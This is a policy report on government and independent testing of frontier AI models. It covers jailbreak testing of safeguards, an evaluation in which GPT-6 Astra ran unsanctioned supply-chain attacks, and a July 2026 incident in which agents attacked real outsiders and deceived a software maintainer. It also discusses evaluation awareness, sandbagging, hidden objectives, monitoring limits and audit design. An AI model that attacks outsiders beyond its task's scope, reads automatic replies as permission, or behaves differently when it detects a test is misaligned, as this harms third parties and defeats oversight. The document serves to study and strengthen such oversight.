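Repeated attempts also showed how much harder an attack had become, which is more useful to a developer than knowing only that a jailbreak exists. AISI concluded that the full system was substantially stronger by the end. Its experts could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, but only with sophisticated techniques. In the process, they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

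Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found weaknesses before and after release, and that the teams were in daily contact during critical phases. After one finding, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to remove the whole class of weakness instead of patching a single example. Because the testers' work continued after they reported the weakness, they could then try the new design.

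CAISI's work with OpenAI shows the value of having time to reconsider a result. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later tested the released product. It found two security flaws and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After more analysis, it found that attackers could, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

Most of these details come from the two companies, which published their accounts on the same day and had good reason to choose examples that reflected well on them. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and the unusually deep access but gives no details of the fixes. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025,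 provides some broader evidence. The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from government testing, because OpenAI, for example, also put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other tests. Every system AISI had examined was still vulnerable, and two months later AISI's red team published the automated technique that beat the best-defended ones. Continuing contact seems to have made the safeguards better, but the work has to continue as long as attackers keep improving.

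### The test of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested what the model could do and whether it would stay within the limits of a task. Several models had recently attacked real outsiders during hacking exercises, including one at AISI. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) turned these incidents into a test in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target gets from someone else, so it can harm many people outside the exercise.

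The team had a language model write 100 scenarios. In each, an agent faced a difficult hacking challenge with a specified target, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other models simulated the computers, websites and people the agent dealt with, so it could not reach anything real. The team ran each scenario five times, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

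GPT-6 Astra tried to put harmful code into an outsider's software, the most serious stage, in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the main comparison model, did so in 6%. GPT-5.5 never did, though the team ran it on fewer scenarios.

The team took the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks in early testing and added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra acted against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49, which is still too many if the targets are real.

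In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. It always got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs. Automatic replies are standard in tests of agents. But a customer who was watching might have said no, so the result probably applies best to agents working unsupervised.

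Souly and colleagues think the main limitation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. They think this may have caused some of the attacks but still find the behaviour concerning. Some runs also reached their time limit before the model had got far, so the true rates in this test could be higher. However, the scenario writers were looking for situations likely to provoke an attack, and OpenAI's normal safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The 29% is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary use. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because both models faced the same kind of test.

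OpenAI's safety overview, by contrast, reported that in the company's own tests GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be correct, since a model can improve on average while getting worse in one difficult situation. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings. AISI's test illustrates this, and shows why it helps to have an outside tester who chooses different questions.

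AISI also warned that its test could miss new kinds of failure because it had built the test from earlier incidents. A full assessment would have to find those too, which AISI called an "urgent and open technical question" (Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026)).

### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI had seen such failures itself two months earlier, when it was running seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in ten of which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

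The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The agents had still been able to act for up to three days before anyone noticed, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

The agents stayed inside the sandbox, which isolated them from AISI's other systems. It did not protect people outside AISI, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

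AISI admitted that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable. It had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the activity began, it had reported that every model tested had attempted to cheat, which it defined to include out-of-scope actions. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly treated the task as impossible to solve without going beyond its limits. Agents also misbehaved in some runs that were configured correctly.

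### Who has to contain, and who has to tell

Responsibility for the incident was shared, though not equally. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained models that would attack strangers to complete an exercise. AISI chose to connect those models to the internet without their usual filters, and only AISI could watch what they did. In government tests, the tester will often be the only one able to watch. In 2024 AISI argued that testers need developers to promise not to log the testers' activity. A developer that has made such a promise cannot notice when an agent goes wrong, so the tester has to be responsible for containing it.

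The tester also has to notify the people affected. Before publishing its report, AISI notified GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity took place. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to tell the users involved. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

At least one developer, OpenAI, had to wait longer. In a post of 4 August on tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) wrote that AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after the discovery. AISI published its own account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily. AISI needed some time to read through the runs and work out which model had done what, but an early call with incomplete information would have been better than a full account six days later, because a developer can warn other testers using the same model.

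The same post describes a separate incident that Irregular, a private security company that tests models for OpenAI, reported to OpenAI on 29 July. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test, and a model broke into a real website. Other developers' models had been involved in related incidents in the same test environment. When several companies use one tester, a mistake in its set-up can affect all of them, and the companies may not know that others were affected unless the tester tells them.

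OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, how it handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and how it sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. It also wanted clearer rules for notification. The plan suggests that OpenAI's existing arrangements had not settled these basic terms well enough for tests of agents.

Anthropic went further and temporarily halted external cyber evaluations, as it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, it had reported that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during evaluations. Stopping tests that might reach strangers' computers makes sense until the testers can contain them. But a halt also keeps outsiders from measuring a model's cyber abilities, possibly while the company keeps developing and using it.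 If only the developer can decide when testing resumes, it could use the halt to avoid scrutiny. An agreement could prevent this by specifying which tests stop after an incident and what the tester has to show before they restart.

### What AISI changed

In its August report, AISI promised to tighten controls on network access and to use monitoring that could flag or block actions during a test. Staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. They would also check more carefully that the agent could solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also reports that AISI had strengthened its test infrastructure and begun to monitor evaluations.

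Their investigation supports the decision not to rely on instructions alone. The team recreated the incident in a simulation. They edited the agent's notes on its earlier work to include both evidence that the people involved were real and an explicit instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This result and the four cases in the GPT-6 Astra test suggest that clear instructions prevent most such attacks but cannot replace technical barriers. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that monitoring has limits too, because a monitor may fail to flag harmful actions if the model's reasoning makes them seem acceptable.

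AISI was investigating its own incident, an awkward position for a body that checks other people's claims. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts and a larger group would get redacted versions. Anthropic published its own analysis. AISI also arranged to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review, the kind of outside examination it asks of developers.

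The Zero Energy runs in the autumn had no internet access. AISI still made a configuration error, but this time it affected only the quality of the measurement and put no outsiders at risk. Testing offline is somewhat less realistic, since a real attacker can look things up and download new tools during an attack. AISI regards the Zero Energy results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

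## Checking what developers say and what tests show

OpenAI answered the Zero Energy result by pointing out that AISI had used a pre-release version. This raised one of four separate questions about any government test: whether the tested model is the one people are using, whether the test brought out everything the model can do, whether the model behaved as it would outside a test, and whether the developer's own statements about training, safeguards and internal use are true. Each question needs its own kind of evidence. A high score on a hacking test, for example, does not show whether the developer later released the same model.

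### Is the tested model the one in use?

Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the name is a poor guide to which version was tested. A version record is better because it lists which saved copy the testers had, on what date, and with which system prompt, filters, tools and limit on computing effort.

Most of that record concerns settings outside the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues call changes to these settings "configuration drift" and warn that even small ones, such as a relaxed filter or a new tool, can matter. A company may also route some customers' requests to a different model, or change the routing at certain times of day. An accurate test of one configuration could then mislead testers about what many customers get.

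A developer can identify a model's weights by computing a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file that contains them. If even one number in the file changes, the hash changes too. When the tested copy and the released copy have the same hash, their weights are for all practical purposes identical. But the developer computes the hash on its own machines, so the testers need some reason to believe that it used the same file it uses to serve customers. Different hashes also don't show that the two copies behave very differently, because developers often round off a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash completely but may change the model's behaviour only slightly.

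Hardware attestation lets testers check which software and weights a chip has loaded without taking the developer's word for it. The chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of what it has loaded, and the testers check the signature. They still have to trust the chip's maker and everyone who has handled the machine, so for the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

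Auditors can also compare the two models from outside. They ask the tested copy and the public product the same questions many times and compare the pattern of answers, which Brundage and colleagues call a statistical model signature. This would probably expose a swapped model, but it could miss a small change because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Even a perfect match is out of date once the developer changes something, so the two sides need to agree on what triggers a retest. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, praises how the US Food and Drug Administration handles this for medical devices containing AI. The manufacturer and the agency agree in advance on which changes the manufacturer may make alone and which conditions require a new review. An agreement on a frontier model could similarly let the developer reword the system prompt without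 a retest but require one after further training. Such an agreement would be harder to write than one for a device that reads X-rays, because training meant to improve a general model's coding might also improve its hacking.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions stop being true. For example, an auditor might state that the conclusions hold for one set of weights without internet access. Anyone could then see that they no longer apply to an agent with a browser.

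### Did the test bring out the model's full ability?

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Rost contrasts this with nuclear inspections, in which officials count centrifuges and measure traces of radioactive material. No similar physical quantity limits what an AI model can do. Testers can see that an agent has broken into a simulated network even if they could not have done it themselves, so Rost overstates the difficulty when he says that AI testers, unlike nuclear inspectors, have to be as capable as the system they test. It is harder to think of the prompts and tools that would bring out an ability nobody has noticed yet.

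Refusals cause a more ordinary error. If a model answers 40 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, gets 35 wrong and refuses 25, it might be able to answer anywhere from 40 to 65 correctly. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which gives the higher figure, according to the passage of its system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. This is a sensible upper limit for one model, but it distorts comparisons between models that refuse at different rates. The post suggests that the few large gains in GPT-6 Astra's biology results may come mainly from this adjustment. Testing a helpful-only version avoids most of this problem.

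A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors look for it using access to the model's internals.

Testers can at least report how hard they tried. If the score was still rising when the computing budget ran out, it is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. If the score levelled off well before then, testers have better evidence of a limit, though only for the methods they used.

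### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time it runs, and the runs are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

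If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. But a popular model could quickly reach ten million uses, and at a 1% failure rate it would fail about 100,000 times. A model that failed once in 10,000 uses would have about a 97% chance of passing all 300 runs, and would then fail about 1,000 times in ten million uses.

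Testers would need about 30 million runs without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in ten million. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price the runs would cost about $5 billion.

The calculation is also too optimistic, because test runs are rarely independent. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model does the same thing every time in a given scenario, they have only 30 independent results instead of 300, and the upper limit is nearly 10%. Real tests fall somewhere between full independence and exact repetition. Runs also often share a simulator, a set of instructions and a grader, and a flaw in any of these affects all the runs.

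Even deciding what counts as one result can be difficult. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a testing tool that can rewind a conversation and try a different continuation, for example after the model has said that it is being tested. If the model does not say so in the second branch, it is unclear whether the session should count as one where it noticed the test. They therefore reported results separately for the last branch, for any branch and as an average over branches.

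The 3/n limit also applies only to situations like those tested. Customers bring tasks the testers did not think of, and attackers look for inputs that make a model fail.

### Did the model behave as it would outside a test?

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual. AISI studied this evaluation awareness and models' willingness to sabotage research in OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and a snapshot of Opus 4.5 from before its release. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. Sonnet 4.5 also played the users and simulated the responses from the computer tools. AISI based the set-up closely on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, because it had found that the standard version of the testing tool often produced unrealistic situations.

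Souly and colleagues measured models' awareness of being tested in two ways. They counted how often a model mentioned, without prompting, that it might be in a test. They also showed the Anthropic models records of test sessions and of AISI's everyday use of Claude Code, and asked which were tests.

| | Mentioned a possible test, without reasoning | Mentioned a possible test, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
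| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Opus 4.5 snapshot | 12.7% | 17.1% |

When the test used ordinary programming tasks, the models could hardly tell the records apart, and even the best was right only 62% of the time. When asked, they did recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests. AISI distinguishes suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, which better simulation can reduce, from suspicion caused by the task itself. Task-driven suspicion may be unavoidable, because being offered a chance to sabotage safety research is a good reason to suspect a test. It undermines the test less if the same task would make the model equally suspicious in real use.

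AISI found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some sessions, but every flagged session that people reviewed was a false alarm. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught, or wait for some other trigger. This possibility calls for more caution about the statistical limit above. If Sonnet 4.5 behaved well whenever it suspected a test, a tester with 300 clean runs should set aside the 36% in which it said it suspected one. That would leave about 190 runs and raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

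That correction works only if a model's suspicion that it is being tested appears in its text. According to the *Evaluation Awareness* notes, Anthropic looked for signs of suspicion in the internal activations of Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, and found them in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Of individual conversation turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both, while another 9.4% were unclear. A tester reading only the text would therefore have caught about one in seven of the turns with clear signs.

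Later system cards do not show the problem going away. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 but thought the awareness had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. It found significantly more spoken awareness in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, described awareness as significant and not always put into words.

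Measures of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, sometimes disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that one of Anthropic's measures showed more awareness in Opus 4.8 than in its recent predecessors, while another showed less. Anthropic seemed confident that the second was wrong. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open-weight models, concludes that no single metric captures evaluation awareness. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

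It is clearer that models can be aware of being tested than how much that awareness changes their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which models that mention a test often behave more safely, and in which altering their awareness can change what they do. But the effect varies in size and even direction between models, and one study of open-weight reasoning models found small effects at most.

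When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals connected with Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, the model became modestly more willing to go along with misuse and harmful system prompts, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This could mean that the normal tests made the model look safer than it is. It could also mean that suspicion helps the model recognise malicious requests, in which case it would help against real attackers too. A government tester would want to know which explanation is right, because only the first is a reason to distrust the test.

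### The argument against relying on behaviour

Seth and Sankarapu think better simulations cannot fully solve this problem, because a model that successfully hides an objective gives the same answers as a model without one. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objective and will not escape control, but most of the evidence they get comes from the model's outputs.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the step from what testers saw to what the developer claims. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability, or to measure bias and robustness within set bounds.

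The argument is sound for a model that hides its objective perfectly. If a model hides it less well, clean results cannot verify that the objective is absent, but they are still evidence. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that their tests would expose it half the time. A clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If the tests would expose it only 1% of the time, the chance falls only to 9.9%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real chance of exposure.

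How much governments demand is also debatable. Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that the evidence in 21 laws, treaties and other frameworks seems to assume with the access outside evaluators routinely get. None of the seven frameworks they discuss in detail gave evaluators enough access to verify all its claims. California's SB 53 did worst and Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary testing scheme, did best. However, Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, and they admit that their ratings partly reflect what they think verifiers should be able to get. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, which is less than requiring proof that a model has no hidden objective.

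Supporters of behavioural testing point to aviation and medical devices, where regulators accept structured arguments from test results without requiring certainty. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this works partly because aircraft and medical devices fail in comparatively well-known ways and operate under conditions limited by physics or chemistry. This seems right, and the comparison is even weaker for a model that can change its behaviour in response to being tested.

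Others propose controlling models instead of verifying their motives. A developer would design its monitoring and restrictions so that even a model with bad objectives could do little harm. Seth and Sankarapu object that control does not address what laws often require. This objection is less convincing because an official deciding whether a company may use a model internally might reasonably care more about the possible harm than about the model's objectives. But control depends on the restrictions working, which testers would have to check.

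Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model to existing voluntary agreements. In their proposed pilot, the developer makes a specific claim, for example that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons, and supports it in three ways:

- A probe reads the model's activations and predicts whether a prompt calls for a refusal.
- Researchers disable or alter the parts they believe produce refusals and show that the model then refuses less.
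- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that this mechanism appeared during that training.

An independent verifier repeats the work in a secure enclave, with a fixed computing budget, and publishes the outcome even if the claim fails. The verifier or another independent body sets the minimum standards beforehand, and the developer cannot negotiate them down. For example, a probe would have to rank a positive case above a negative one at least 95% of the time.

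The pilot has two weaknesses. The more serious is that evidence from inside a model could be just as fragile while looking more scientific, which Seth and Sankarapu call the strongest objection to their proposal. They hope that agreement between three methods will protect against this. But if researchers build all three around the same known examples, the methods could agree and still miss a new kind of deception, much as the probes of Goyal and colleagues missed unfamiliar lies. The second weakness is that ordinary tests already address the example claim fairly well. Success would show that outsiders can reproduce this kind of evidence, but it would not settle the question of hidden objectives.

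Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler methods could run in enclaves today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set could not yet run on models above about 400 billion. They would change their minds about the whole argument if, for example, behavioural tests began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release, or if pilots showed that looking inside models added nothing.

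### Are the developer's statements true?

Some of the most important facts are about the company and cannot be learned by examining the model. For example, a developer may say that it has not secretly trained a larger model, that it ran a test as described, or that its staff use an unreleased model only under supervision.

Auditors can check a company's statements about training through compute accounting, which means tracking what the company used its computing power for. If its chips could have done 100 units of work last year and its records account for 80, auditors can ask about the other 20. Brundage and colleagues note that such a gap may indicate that the company is trying to mislead auditors or does not fully understand its own activities. They consider the method technically difficult, so less intensive audits will probably have to take these statements on trust.

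Auditors can check a company's statements about safeguards by rerunning a sample of its internal tests and comparing the results. They can also read release checklists and records of escalated warnings, then ask staff whether people follow the procedure. A written rule that a safety team must approve each launch does little if managers regularly overrule the team.

Auditors can easily miss internal use because they tend to examine the developer's best-known product. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". A developer may have research models, early versions for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. It may also protect its public API well but leave the stored weights exposed.

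### When inspection deters concealment

Auditors cannot check every statement, so much of the value of an inspection comes from how companies behave because they might be inspected. Game theorists have studied this since the 1960s, initially for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which also covers accounting and environmental monitoring. Inspection is a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide a violation.

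Suppose a developer gains g by concealing a problem and loses L if an inspector catches it. The inspector turns up with probability q and, once there, detects the problem with probability d. The developer is caught with probability qd, so its expected payoff from concealment is:

(1 − qd) × g − qd × L

Honesty has a payoff of zero. Concealment does not pay if the expression is zero or less, which means:

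qd ≥ g / (g + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for arms control treaties, using a single probability of detection.

As an illustration, suppose a developer gains 10 by concealing a problem and loses 90 if caught. The chance of being caught must then be at least 10/100, or 10%, to deter concealment. An inspector who detects a quarter of problems (d = 0.25) must inspect at least 40% of the time. If the inspector detects only one problem in 20, even constant inspection is not enough.

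Now suppose the developer faces no consequences for being caught, so L = 0. The threshold becomes 10/10, or 100%. Even an inspector who was present every time and never missed anything would only make the developer indifferent. With d = 0.25, no amount of inspection is enough. L can be a fine or the loss of customers, contracts or officials' trust, but without some such loss, more frequent testing cannot deter concealment on its own.

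Repeated inspections help if a problem persists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a defect in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular defect is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. The three-audit figure assumes that each audit draws a new sample and has an independent chance of success. Repeating a method that cannot detect the defect does not improve the chance of finding it.

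A larger penalty does not necessarily produce more honesty. When inspections cost money and the inspector has not committed to a schedule, a larger penalty can lead the inspector to inspect less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". In Avenhaus's model of ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, the inspection rate settles at the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors would check one passenger in 20, and doubling the fine would halve that rate.

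An inspector can avoid this by announcing its policy first and sticking to it. In *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016), an inspector who commits to a random schedule gets lawful behaviour as long as inspections remain. A testing institute could likewise publish the share of model updates it will retest and choose which ones at random. It should avoid letting a developer know when the year's inspections have run out.

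False alarms make deterrence harder because honest developers can be penalized too. Suppose each inspection in the example above also had a one in five chance of wrongly accusing an honest developer, who would then lose 50. The inspector would have to inspect about 67% of the time instead of 40%.

The game assumes that the developer knows about the problem and chooses to hide it. A company that hasn't noticed what its agents are doing isn't hiding anything, so the threat of punishment can only make it check more carefully. The game also assumes that the inspector has access, which the developer controls under a voluntary agreement. Because nobody has reliable figures for g, L or d, the game is most useful for finding which part of an arrangement is too weak.

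### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which are meant to show how strong a conclusion an audit can support. Higher levels give auditors more time, more access and less need to rely on the company's word, which raises the chance of detection. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What remains unverified |
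|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; whether practice matches the documents; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access; reruns of internal tests; training-log samples; decision records; a check that the audited model is the deployed one | Anything outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
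| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; compute accounting; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

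The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it projected that level 2 would become feasible by the middle of the year. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

An auditor can make different claims at each level. At level 1, an auditor might say that a three-week test through an API found no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor could say that the company followed its release procedure and that its own results held up when repeated. The auditor would need level 3 to say that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

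Government work does not always fit one of these levels. AISI's months of safeguard testing with OpenAI went deeper technically than level 1 requires, but OpenAI's and AISI's accounts do not describe a review of how the company makes decisions. The Hugging Face investigators read raw reasoning and interviewed staff, but they had only six days and largely depended on OpenAI to select the records. A single level for either would leave out what a reader most needs to know, so an audit report should probably give the evidence for each claim as well as the overall level.

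The levels also measure confidence in the company better than confidence in the model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques could remain even at level 3. Even if auditors confirmed every training run, read every decision record and found the staff completely honest, the model might still have an objective that neither the auditors nor the developer had found.

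## Who learns the results, and what follows from them

The developer usually gets the most detailed account of the test results, while other agencies, foreign governments, legislators and the public get shorter versions or nothing. Britain's AISI publishes many of its findings. CAISI, its US counterpart, did too until June 2026, when White House officials reportedly told it to stop. Neither country requires anyone to act on a bad result.

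### Where a finding goes

A developer needs enough detail to reproduce a weakness, such as the prompts that got past a filter. In 2025, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on the company's biological safeguards, and the public learned about them only in outline.

Developers may learn less from the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, because the agencies share its results only "as appropriate". In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd took this to mean that the director of the NSA decides (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). A company might therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold but not which tasks it had completed. Withholding those details protects the test but leaves the company with little information for fixing the problem or disputing the result.

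According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the British government uses the institute's findings in its daily dealings with companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. The factsheet does not specify what each group receives or who may withhold it. In the United States, CAISI can share results with the specialists in its TRAINS Taskforce.

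AISI and CAISI have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes. When they test a model together, as they did with Kimi K3, both governments have the same evidence. A classified American result is harder to share, because British officials would normally need a security clearance and the classifying agency's consent to see it.

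Legislators depend largely on what the testers publish. Budd's letter cites a newspaper article as its source for the halt in CAISI's publications. Brianna Rosen of the think tank IAPS argued that confidence in the executive order would depend on balancing national security with transparency and congressional oversight.

The public gets results in several forms, and the author of each has different reasons to leave things out.

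| Form | Who writes it | Who can read it | Who can cut or withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI report | AISI | Anyone | AISI, within its confidentiality terms with the developer |
| Summary in a system card | The developer | Anyone | The developer |
| CAISI assessment since June 2026 | CAISI | Government agencies, and developers when CAISI shares it | White House officials, according to press reports |
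| Classified benchmark result | The agencies named in the executive order | Cleared officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The director of the NSA, in Budd's reading |

AISI's reports include a broad overview and studies of single models. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, combined two years of tests on subjects such as hacking, biology and safeguards. Its study of GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks gave the number of runs, the scoring and the main weaknesses of the method, so outsiders could judge how far to trust the 29% figure. A system card, by contrast, usually has room for only a few sentences on an outside test.

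Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI, and took this as a sign that AISI had been better at the work. AISI has several times CAISI's staff and money, but the cards are weak evidence of what CAISI found, because the developers chose what to include and CAISI was under instructions not to publish.

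### How American publication stopped

CAISI used to publish assessments under its own name. In September 2025 it reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and on 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the executive order. The article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on anonymous sources. They said that CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies, but that the halt had put its future in doubt. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

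The sources disagreed about the motive. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations, and resented an order that seemed to give a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had argued for preserving CAISI's role. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross, but the statement quoted in the article does not address the halt.

Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. On 25 June, a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

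Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, though Budd's letter shows that at least one senator had asked earlier. When PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the same story on 8 November, the centre, by then called CAISSI, had still not resumed the reports. The reason the Journal's sources gave does not easily explain such a long halt, because the White House said the agencies had finished the testing framework by the beginning of August.

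The halt was not quite total. CAISI and AISI jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and Scale AI later released DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with CAISI. Neither was an assessment of an unreleased American model.

### What private evaluators may publish

If government testers don't disclose their results, the public has to rely more on private evaluators. The White House accord of September 2026 commits six companies to using an external auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify how the reviews should work or who may publish them.

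That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two anonymous sources who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The talks concerned embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with standing access to its systems and staff. The companies worried that these evaluators would take secrets to competitors, and discussed having employees watch them work and barring them from working at two developers at once.

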